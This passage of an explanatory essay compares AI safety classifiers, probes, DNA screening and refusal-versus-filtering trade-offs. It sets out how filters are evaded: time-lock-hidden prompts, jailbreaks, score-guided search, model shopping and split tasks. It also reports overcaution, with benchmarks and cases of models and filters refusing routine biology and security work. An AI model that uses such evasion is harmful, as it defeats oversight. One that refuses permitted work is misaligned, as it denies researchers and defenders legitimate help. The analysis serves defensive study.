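Google has tried using probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are especially hard to identify because a request to break into a system can closely resemble a request to secure one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with whole language models instructed to spot attacks. The table shows a simple linear probe, their improved probe and three versions of Gemini.

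| Classifier | False alarms on harmless security questions | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 11% | 14% | 99% | 48% |
| Improved probe | 7% | 9% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26% | 11% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 9% | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% | 13% | 34% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens. If 50 alarming tokens sit among 900,000 harmless ones, the average barely changes. The improved probe scores each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. It needed only short prompts for training, which is useful because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

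False alarms on harmless security questions fell steadily from the weakest of the three Gemini versions to the strongest, Pro. This would be expected if telling harmless requests from harmful ones takes knowledge. But Pro also missed more short attacks than the other two, so it may just have been more lenient.

The improved probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by using the probe for clear cases and sending the doubtful ones, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. They remain weak against people who adapt to them, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

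### A nuclear classifier built around secrets

Most knowledge about virology is public, but governments keep much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons secret. A company can't train a classifier on facts it isn't allowed to see, and it can't judge whether an answer comes too close to them.

Anthropic worked on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share it with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier.

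The agency had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could show the other its best test material. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The agency checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier.

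The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures reveal something about the test. If every error was a missed harm, the harmful share h satisfies

0.052 × h = 0.038,

so h is about 73 per cent. In a set of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. With no false alarms in 80 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 3 or 4 per cent, which would be far too much for a service where almost nobody asks how to build a bomb.

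The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on some of Claude's real traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing them. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified these as talk about current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

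In this case, a list of indicators was enough for the classifier to recognise requests for help building the weapon, even though the people who knew how to build it worked at a different institution. This strongly supports the weak form of the dependence, in which a safeguard needs only part of the capability. However, if a warning sign is secret, the agency presumably left it off the list, and the classifier cannot learn it.

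### Why a weak filter must miss some prompts

The experiments leave open whether a good enough outside filter could catch everything. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models it can't. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The filter's builders can send prompts to the model and see its answers, but the working filter can't see the model's weights or activations.
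2. The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
3. Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through, which rules out blanket refusal.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little time to make and a long time to solve, however many computers work on them.

Under these assumptions, for any source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a corresponding source of harmful prompts that no filter of this kind can distinguish from the harmless source.

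A well-known time-lock puzzle asks for the remainder when r raised to the power 2^t is divided by n, where n is the product of two primes. The only known way for an outsider to find it is to start with r and then square and take the remainder t times. With r = 2, n = 55 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, and the last one is the answer. The puzzle's maker knows that 55 = 5 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Dividing 2¹⁰ by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 leaves a remainder of 24, and dividing 2²⁴ by 55 leaves 16. With enormous primes and t in the billions, the shortcut is still quick, but the repeated squaring takes a very long time.

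In the proof, an attacker hides harmful requests behind such puzzles. A program that writes harmless prompts uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker replaces those numbers with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted so that only the puzzle's answer unlocks it. Both look random, so the resulting prompt looks like a harmless one. The model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

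The filter fails because it has too little time, and it could still fail if it were trained on every fact in virology. The theorem is therefore about a general ability to decode, like the ability to read text in screenshots, and doesn't show how much biology a biology classifier needs.

The paper also proves less about real chatbots than its title suggests. The model in the proof is built to find and obey hidden messages, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. No ordinary chatbot reconstructs the random numbers behind its prompts. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many harmful prompts a filter would miss on Claude or Gemini. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. The 2026 attacks on Anthropic's classifiers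 already used a looser version of their construction, giving the chatbot something it could decode and the classifiers could not.

Real systems have two defences that the main theorem leaves out. One is to check the answer, which may be plainly harmful even if the attacker hid the request well. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It applies when harm is hard to recognise from the answer, and they grant that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to recognise. Harm is usually easier to recognise in instructions for making a weapon than in one of their examples, a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

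The other defence is a probe that reads the model's activations. It needs little time of its own because the model has already decoded the request. A probe trained on ordinary requests might still fail to recognise a decrypted one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this failure.

Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence and judgement can't be separated. Their proof shows that a filter can't guarantee safety if it sees only the text and uses less computing power than the model. It doesn't rule out a separate filter as powerful as the model. They set that option aside because a company with such a filter could use it in place of the model. But a company might have good reasons to keep both. A filter that only answers yes or no gives an attacker much less useful information than a chatbot does, although even those answers can be misused.

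Companies repair filters after each failure. A jailbreak of Fable 5 led the American government to impose export controls, and by July 2026 Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones.

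Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, and it kept the same biological safeguards. The model had become more capable at cybersecurity, and Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it worked on its classifiers. The classifiers made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but they still blocked some harmless work and triggered more often than those on the less capable Claude Opus 5.

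## Detectors that can help produce what they detect

Even a classifier that can't write a protocol can help someone who has many ideas but doesn't know which would work. They submit each idea and keep the ones the classifier flags. This method, called generate-and-test, is routine in engineering and drug research. The ideas can come from a crude or even random program, as long as the classifier is good.

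### The arithmetic of generate-and-test

Suppose a program proposes 100,000 candidates, of which 0.1 per cent, or 100, are harmful. A detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, so it flags 90 harmful candidates and 999 harmless ones. The harmful share of the flagged candidates is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8.3%,

about 83 times the share in the original pile. If the only other way to find out is to make each candidate and test it in a laboratory, the detector reduces the work from about 1,000 tests per success to about 12.

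In general, if p is the harmful share of the candidates, s the share of harmful ones the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

enrichment = s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

When harm is rare, this is close to s/f, which is 90 here. The same ratio determines how many of a safeguard's refusals are correct, so a developer who reduces false alarms to spare honest users also makes the detector more useful for searching.

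| False-alarm rate | Harmful candidates flagged | Harmless candidates flagged | Harmful share of flagged | Laboratory tests per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% | 112 |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 2 |

These savings matter only if the attacker has no other easy way to tell success from failure. Someone faking a photograph of a politician, for example, can judge the result by looking at it and doesn't need a detector.

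To help someone produce a harm, the detector must also respond to the harm itself. A classifier that screens a chatbot's answers detects whether a text looks like forbidden help, and it may flag a fluent but wrong protocol as readily as a correct one. An amateur who used it to filter answers would collect texts that look dangerous without learning which ones work.

The arithmetic also assumes that the candidates don't depend on the detector. If a program keeps altering candidates to make the detector flag them, it will find harmless ones that the detector wrongly flags, and the harmful share could be well below 8.3 per cent.

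### Why scores give more away

How much a detector helps a search depends on what it reports. A program that only recognises virology is useless for finding dangerous viruses among candidates that are all viruses. It flags every candidate, so dangerous viruses are no more common in the flagged set than in the original one (an enrichment of 1).

An attacker can use a yes/no harm detector to pick out dangerous candidates, but not to tell how close the others came. If the detector scores how harmful something is, the attacker can improve a candidate step by step, making small changes and keeping those that raise the score.

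For example, a combination lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations. If it only opens or stays shut, a thief may have to try them all. If it also displays how many digits are correct, the thief can turn one dial at a time, watch the number, and open the lock in fewer than 60 tries. A score usually saves less work in biology and chemistry, where two changes that each help may cancel out when combined, but it can still save a great deal.

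Someone with a copy of the detector's weights is even better off. They can run the detector as many times as they like, and for many kinds of neural network they can calculate directly which small changes to an input would raise its score fastest.

### A toxicity predictor in reverse

Drug companies avoid making poisons by using models that predict toxicity. In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* what happened when Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reversed one of these models. In his slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins reproduces part of the article and looks back on the reaction to it.

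The company had software that generates new molecules, guided by models that predict their effects. Normally, predicted toxicity counted against a molecule. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new science might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. For the talk, the team made toxicity count in a molecule's favour. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the software generated about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and unfamiliar molecules predicted to be more toxic.

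The team had spent decades using computers to improve human health, and wrote that it had been naive about misuse. Its software already gave it everything a search needs: a generator, a graded score and unlimited queries.

The 40,000 results are predictions, and none of the molecules was made or tested in the experiment. If the 8.3 per cent from the worked example applied, about 3,300 of them would be as dangerous as the model predicted, but nobody knows the real share. A search for high scores also tends to select molecules that the model wrongly rates as highly toxic. The best evidence that the model predicted real toxicity is that the results included agents already known to be deadly. But the team was looking for poisons of a known kind, so finding some is less surprising than it sounds. Even if a prediction is correct, someone would still have to make the substance, store it and release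 it without being killed to use it as a weapon.

The team withheld details of its approach from the article, although the reviewers could see them. According to Ekins, the Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then removed more details. The omissions make the experiment harder to copy and harder for other scientists to check.

Opinions of the result differed. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a news item from Lentzos's university, called it a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to look for drugs. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* called the result striking. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, partly because the world already has enough such agents.

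That objection is a strong reply to the idea that attackers were waiting for new molecules. It's weaker where controls depend on lists of known substances, since a new molecule might not be listed. But the experiment didn't show that anyone could make such a molecule.

Ekins's slides list ten recommendations, including waiting lists for new tools and access through an API, so that the owner can control who uses a model and how. He also questions whether the work should have been done, and recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting. Access controls would help with models that are hard to rebuild, but this one learned from a public database, and its generator resembled readily available open-source software. Companies also can't stop predicting toxicity, because patients would then get more dangerous medicines.

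### Lists of dangerous DNA

Some companies that make DNA to order for laboratories check each order for pieces of dangerous organisms, which requires a list of dangerous sequences. Much of such a list would reveal little, because the genomes of well-known viruses are public. The list becomes more sensitive when scientists add a newly noticed threat.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, which is designed to screen DNA orders while keeping both the orders and the list of hazardous sequences private. Its database holds short pieces of those sequences, along with variants that its designers predict would still function. Without the variants, a customer might get past the check by changing a few letters. But predicting which changes leave a dangerous function intact is also a step towards designing something dangerous, so it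 comes closer to the restricted capability than compiling a plain list does.

The software cuts an order into overlapping pieces of a fixed length and checks whether any of them is in the database. The customer doesn't want to reveal the order, which may be a trade secret, and the database's keepers don't want to reveal its contents. The simplest solution is to hash the pieces and the database entries and compare the hashes.

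Hashing alone does little to protect the list if someone steals it and knows the hash function. A virus with a genome of 30,000 letters has fewer than 30,000 pieces of any given length. The thief could hash them all on a laptop and see which hashes are on the list, so the stolen list would work as a detector with unlimited queries.

SecureDNA therefore also has a keyserver, a separate computer that takes part in the hashing. In a standard version of this technique, the keyserver holds a secret number k, and nobody can compute a hash without its help. It can give that help without seeing the piece of DNA:

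1. The DNA company's software turns the piece into a number h, picks a random number r and sends hʳ to the keyserver.
2. The keyserver raises what it receives to the power k and returns hʳᵏ.
3. The software undoes r, which leaves hᵏ, and looks for this value in a database that stores only such values.

The calculations use remainders after division by a large prime number. If the prime is only 23, and h = 2, r = 3 and k = 7, the software sends 2³ = 8. The keyserver calculates 8⁷ and returns the remainder, 12. To undo r, the software raises 12 to the fourth power and gets a remainder of 13. The fourth power undoes the third because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, and 3 × 4 is one more than 11. The remainder of 2⁷ = 128 is also 13, so the software gets the right hash without receiving k, and the keyserver receives only 8. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone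 to work backwards.

SecureDNA's designers wanted the database to reveal nothing about its contents beyond a yes or no. They also describe a way for scientists to add a new threat without revealing it to either the keyserver or the database. Someone who submits many orders could still learn about the list from the answers, so its secrecy also depends on who can submit orders and how many they can submit.

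*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found weaknesses in how SecureDNA ties the database's replies to particular requests. If a DNA synthesiser reconnected to the database within the same encrypted session, an attacker could swap one reply for another. The paper calls the vulnerability latent because it depends on such a reconnection. The attack threatens the accuracy of the replies more than the secrecy of the list.

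A larger gap, unrelated to cryptography, is that a malicious buyer can avoid screening. According to the same analysis, the buyer can send the order to a laboratory that doesn't screen, or buy a synthesis machine for less than $50,000. The SecureDNA Foundation wants regulation that would make screening universal.

### Finding images of child sexual abuse

A detector of child sexual abuse images would save an offender little effort in a search, because they can already see what a picture shows. Here the main risk comes from the images developers need to build the detector.

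Matching known images requires the least access to them. British police keep the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files found in their investigations. According to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), border officers can check a phone against this database in about 15 seconds. The scan looks only for known files and doesn't download them. If it finds a match, the officer gets an alert but doesn't see the image.

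To find images that aren't in the database, a classifier has to learn what abuse looks like. The most direct way is to train it on examples, which are records of crimes against children. Each extra copy could leak, which would harm the victims again. The same collection could also train a generator. The factsheet describes offenders who fine-tune ordinary image generators on abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and then sell the results.

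Few organisations can therefore hold the training data, but many will soon need the detectors. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British regulator Ofcom finalised rules on 16 November requiring large platforms to look for abuse images that nobody has fingerprinted. The requirement covers only content that users share publicly, and takes effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and works to get them removed, reports in *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* that Ofcom also extended the matching of known images to more sites, including pornography services. A platform that can't lawfully collect training images will presumably have to use a classifier built by an organisation that can.

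### Testing generators without breaking the law

Developers have a similar problem when they test whether an image generator can produce abuse images. The most direct test is to try to generate one, which creates an abuse image if the safeguards fail.

A thorough test also takes many attempts. If a generator produces a forbidden image once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 attempts is

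(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A tester who wants to be 95 per cent confident that a generator produces illegal images in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the generator were worse than that, the tester would probably create several illegal images during the test.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law blocked companies from doing such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk. As a result, developers couldn't check whether their safeguards worked. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explained that testers could commit an offence even by accidentally producing a criminal image.

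In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), its announcement, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. It also promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson presented the defence to the House of Lords later that month (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

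The defence is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which came into force on 29 June 2026. These sections let the government write regulations that protect the testers it approves, but they don't authorise anyone themselves. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before testers can rely on them. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, let the government suspend or withdraw it, and make breaches an offence punishable by a fine. They can also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made or shared without consent.

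The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a generator adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The planned defence would also cover it, so that an authorised tester could examine a generator seized from an offender.

The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology can create forbidden material, or whether someone built or adapted it to do so. The definition doesn't mention collecting images to train a detector, so a developer would probably need another legal basis for that.

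The defence also permits testing but does not require it. The Internet Watch Foundation raised this objection in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* before the Act passed, and asked for compulsory checks before an AI system goes on sale. Permission helps a careful company, but it does little about a careless one or about a generator already circulating as an open-weight model.

### Keeping a detector out of the wrong hands

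Detectors are safer when they give coarse answers and the operator limits how many queries each person can make. At the rates in the worked example, an attacker would need about 1,100 queries on average to find one harmful candidate that the detector flags. With a limit of 100 queries, the chance of finding one is about 9 per cent, and the attacker would also get about one false alarm on average. Someone who opens 50 accounts can get around the limit, so the operator also has to check identities.

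Each of these restrictions is much weaker without the other. A hundred queries would be more than enough to open the lock that shows how many digits are correct, and a yes/no detector with no limit on queries can still guide a long search. For DNA orders, a single answer for the whole order reveals less than one for each piece, but it also makes it harder for an honest customer to find the cause of a false alarm.

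Keeping the detector and its list secret stops people from querying the detector without limit, but it also stops outsiders from finding errors. A traveller whose phone sets off an alert has to trust that the police database contains only abuse images. If a company rejects a laboratory's order, the laboratory can't check the hazard list for a mistake. One remedy is to let an independent auditor inspect the list or test the detector in private, but this adds another person who could leak it.

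A police force or a nuclear agency may already hold the dangerous material, so letting it build the detector creates fewer new copies than giving the material to an AI company. The American nuclear agency did something similar when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs but kept its secrets to itself. SecureDNA goes further by dividing the work between computers, so that the operator of one can't simply read the list. Dividing the work is easiest when the detector looks for exact matches, but face recognition needs approximate ones, so a company that holds a face database can usually use it to search for anyone in it.

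No custodian can keep the toxicity predictor secret, because other people can rebuild it from public data. Controls on detectors like this have to apply later, when someone tries to buy the ingredients or equipment to make what the search found.

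## Refusal and removal compared under different threats

An attacker who gets past a model's refusals has access to everything it learned in training. A model that was never trained on the subject can reveal little about it, even if it complies with every request, but it is also of little use to a vaccine laboratory. Which approach is safer depends largely on how often refusals fail, and that rate differs greatly between a model on a company's servers and one that anyone can download.

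### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, put a number on what refusals hide. Working at the research organisation FAR.AI, they defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

D = K × C,

where K is the share of questions it gets right on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice exam for dangerous knowledge, and C is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is D for a model without its safeguards minus D for the same model with them.

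A more direct test would be to ask models for real help with a weapon and have experts grade the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous, so they measured the two factors on different questions. WMDP's questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The scoring program also takes whichever option the model assigns the highest probability, so even a model that tends to refuse gets a score. To measure compliance, they had one language model write 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and another judge whether each reply complied.

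They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Exam scores rose with size from about 55 to about 85 per cent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically less than 5 per cent to up to 95 per cent. D therefore stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size, but grew with size once the safeguards were removed. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

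A developer who tested only the finished models would see little difference in risk between a small Llama model and the largest one. However, the study covered only two model families, both from 2024, whose refusals came from ordinary fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that D may be too high if a model does worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in the exam.

### A worked comparison

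D also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Corrected for the 25 per cent that guessing alone would score, a model's knowledge is

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. By this measure the largest Llama knows about twice as much as the smallest (0.80 against 0.40), although its raw score is only about half as high again.

In an invented example, Model A has its full knowledge and almost always refuses harmful requests, while Model B was trained on filtered data and never refuses.

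| | Model A (refuses) | Model B (filtered) |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 70% | 30% |
| Knowledge, corrected for guessing | 0.60 | 0.067 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 2% | 100% |
| Effective dangerous capability | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| The same if compliance is 95% for A | 0.57 | 0.067 |

At 2 per cent compliance, A is the safer model, and it remains so until its compliance passes 0.067 / 0.60, or about 11 per cent. Using raw scores would put the crossover at 0.30 / 0.70, or 43 per cent, and make filtering look much worse than it is.

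A compliance rate of 2 per cent is less safe than it seems, because people can ask again. If each attempt at a question had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, someone who asked six times would have a chance of just over 11 per cent (1 − 0.98⁶) of getting an answer. In practice, attempts aren't independent. The model may refuse some questions every time, and somebody with a reliable jailbreak may get answers to nearly every question, so an average over ordinary users is a poor guide to how often the person the developer is worried about would succeed.

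B already complies with everything, so it becomes more dangerous only if its knowledge increases. Most threats raise either A's compliance or B's knowledge.

### Models on a company's servers

A provider can keep A's compliance low by adding other safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues replayed attacks on a refusal-trained model, adding two classifiers cut the success rate from 14 to 0.5 per cent. If A performed like that, adding the classifiers would change it from slightly more dangerous than B to far safer.

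Many models fall far short of this, even when nobody is trying to trick them. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 risky biology questions to 52 models in *BioTIER*. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only eight models, all versions of Claude, refused more than 90 per cent. If the other 44 had as much dangerous knowledge as Model A, a filtered model that answered everything would be safer than any of them. The test recorded only whether a model gave the information requested, not whether that information was correct.

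Providers can also strengthen or weaken a hosted model's safeguards within weeks. Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, with almost no change in how often it answered harmless questions. GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent.

### Published and stolen weights

Once the weights are public, nobody can keep A's compliance at 2 per cent. If it rises to 95 per cent, A is more than eight times as dangerous as B. To close that gap, someone would have to teach B the missing knowledge, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still knew much less than the unfiltered one after long retraining. Honest users can also accidentally weaken A's refusals when they train it further, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that these users might then share the altered model.

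Many open-weight models refuse so little that an attacker doesn't need to remove their safeguards. The strictest in BioTIER, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1 per cent of the risky questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues call the search for a permissive model "model shopping". This practice limits what one developer can achieve by refusing or filtering.

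A new model adds danger only if it offers an attacker something that existing models and other sources don't. In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this added danger the marginal risk and recommend judging releases by it. Open-weight models still trail the best hosted ones, so a strict refusal on a leading hosted model withholds something, as does a filter on the most capable open model.

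Theft makes A as dangerous as if its weights were public, though in fewer hands. If p is the chance of theft, A's average danger is

0.012 × (1 − p) + 0.57 × p,

which passes B's 0.067 when p reaches about 10 per cent. This calculation favours filtering too much, because it counts one thief as heavily as the whole public. But a group that can rob a leading AI company is also more likely than most to have the staff and laboratories to use what it took.

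### Search tools and split tasks

Web search weakens removal, because a filtered model can still use what it looks up. Suppose search raises B's corrected knowledge to 0.50 and adds nothing to A's. Since B never refuses, its effective dangerous capability is also 0.50, and A would be safer at any compliance rate below 83 per cent. However, a developer could also train B to refuse. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse questions on a whole subject. A provider could also screen the search results.

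An attacker who splits a harmful task into ordinary-looking questions is hard for both models to stop. Many of the questions concern general biology, which a narrow filter doesn't remove, so B can answer them. B may also lack the knowledge to recognize the harmful task behind them. A might recognize it, but the decisive fact is often outside the conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which can read like any other message about an urgent deadline. The fraud is on the linked web page, which the model writing the email isn't shown.

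Knowledgeable models often miss a hazard even when they have the evidence. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 46 tasks whose danger becomes clear only when the model analyses the attached data, and 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. The study's 16 combinations of models and agent software refused 1 to 62 per cent of the hazardous tasks and 7 to 74 per cent of the routine ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which seem to react to words such as "pathogen".

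Wintermute and colleagues then asked the models to judge the tasks instead of carrying them out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13 per cent when asked to carry them out. The sample was small because the filters had blocked so many runs. A model needs knowledge of biology to find this kind of hazard, but that knowledge doesn't ensure that it will.

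An account's history provides more evidence than a single question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reviewing hundreds of queries afterwards is far easier than judging each one as it arrives. According to McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity. The people in its case studies were working scientists.

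### What software defenders lose

Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both attacking and repairing it. Removing a model's ability to find flaws would therefore take it from attackers and defenders alike. Developers may not be able to remove it, because a model that can program can recover much of that ability.

This became a political dispute in June 2026, when a jailbreak led to the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon had found that the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept, programs that exploit a flaw to show it is real. Attackers can adapt these programs, but security teams also use them to confirm that a flaw matters and, after repairing it, to check that the exploit no longer works.

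Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. Some experts feared that AI companies would respond by removing abilities that defenders already relied on. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, wrote that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the government has since lifted its export controls.

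Who benefits from a newly found flaw depends on timing. A company that finds one in its own unreleased code can fix it before anyone is at risk. If the program already runs on millions of computers, an attacker needs only one that nobody has updated. Defenders therefore gain most when they get the ability to find flaws first or can use it more freely than attackers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports, without giving numbers, that testers used GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.5, to confirm serious flaws before its limited release in May.

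Refusals can keep defenders from getting help. A security writer at AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help explain malicious code in a poisoned software package. Claude Code refused, although the code was part of a worm that targeted Claude Code. Its reply linked to a programme through which security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's rules already distinguished between two kinds of cyber activity. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes blocking activities with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, and risky ones that defenders also carry out, such as exploiting a flaw. Only the second kind was open to exemptions through that programme. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is too crude for cybersecurity. It proposes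 judging requests on several features that affect whether an answer would help attackers more than defenders. Judging those features takes more knowledge of security than recognising the topic does.

### What biologists lose

Safeguards in biology can also react too broadly. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of protein-design tasks, each with three versions that differ only in their target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from a toxin or tightly regulated pathogen. Even the riskiest version could be legitimate work, because designing a protein that attaches to a toxin can be a step towards an antidote. Across nineteen models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

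A high refusal rate did not mean good judgement. Weidener and colleagues measured judgement with Youden's J, which in this setting is

J = P(refuse | riskier target) − P(refuse | harmless target).

A model that refuses everything or refuses at random has a J of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 per cent lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts, which suggests that it refused more of the harmless ones.

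Wintermute and colleagues' routine tasks included designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. OpenAI's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks before they reached GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4 per cent. Most of the 52 models tested on BioTIER's 144 harmless questions answered more than 98 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 per cent, and most of the questions it refused were close to dangerous subjects, which is where vaccine developers work.

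When a model works as an agent, one false refusal can stop the whole job. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false refusal, only about 36 per cent of jobs (0.95²⁰) finish without one.

Refusals can also push researchers towards models with fewer safeguards. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about saponin, a soap-like plant compound that breaks open human cells, making a microbe's DNA easier to find in a patient's sample. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist marked the answers, giving 85 per cent to the best two, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75 per cent to Opus 5's. This was one question marked by one person, but a researcher who meets such refusals often enough has good reason to switch.

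Removal could harm a vaccine laboratory even more. Suppose the laboratory needs the same knowledge that the exam measures, and Model A wrongly refuses a share f of its questions. The laboratory then gets 0.60 × (1 − f) from A and 0.067 from B, so A is more useful unless it refuses more than 89 per cent of the laboratory's questions. A is therefore both safer and more useful than B if it refuses more than 89 per cent of harmful questions and less than 89 per cent of the laboratory's.

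A refusal also at least tells a scientist to look elsewhere, whereas a filtered model may make up an answer.

### Vetted access

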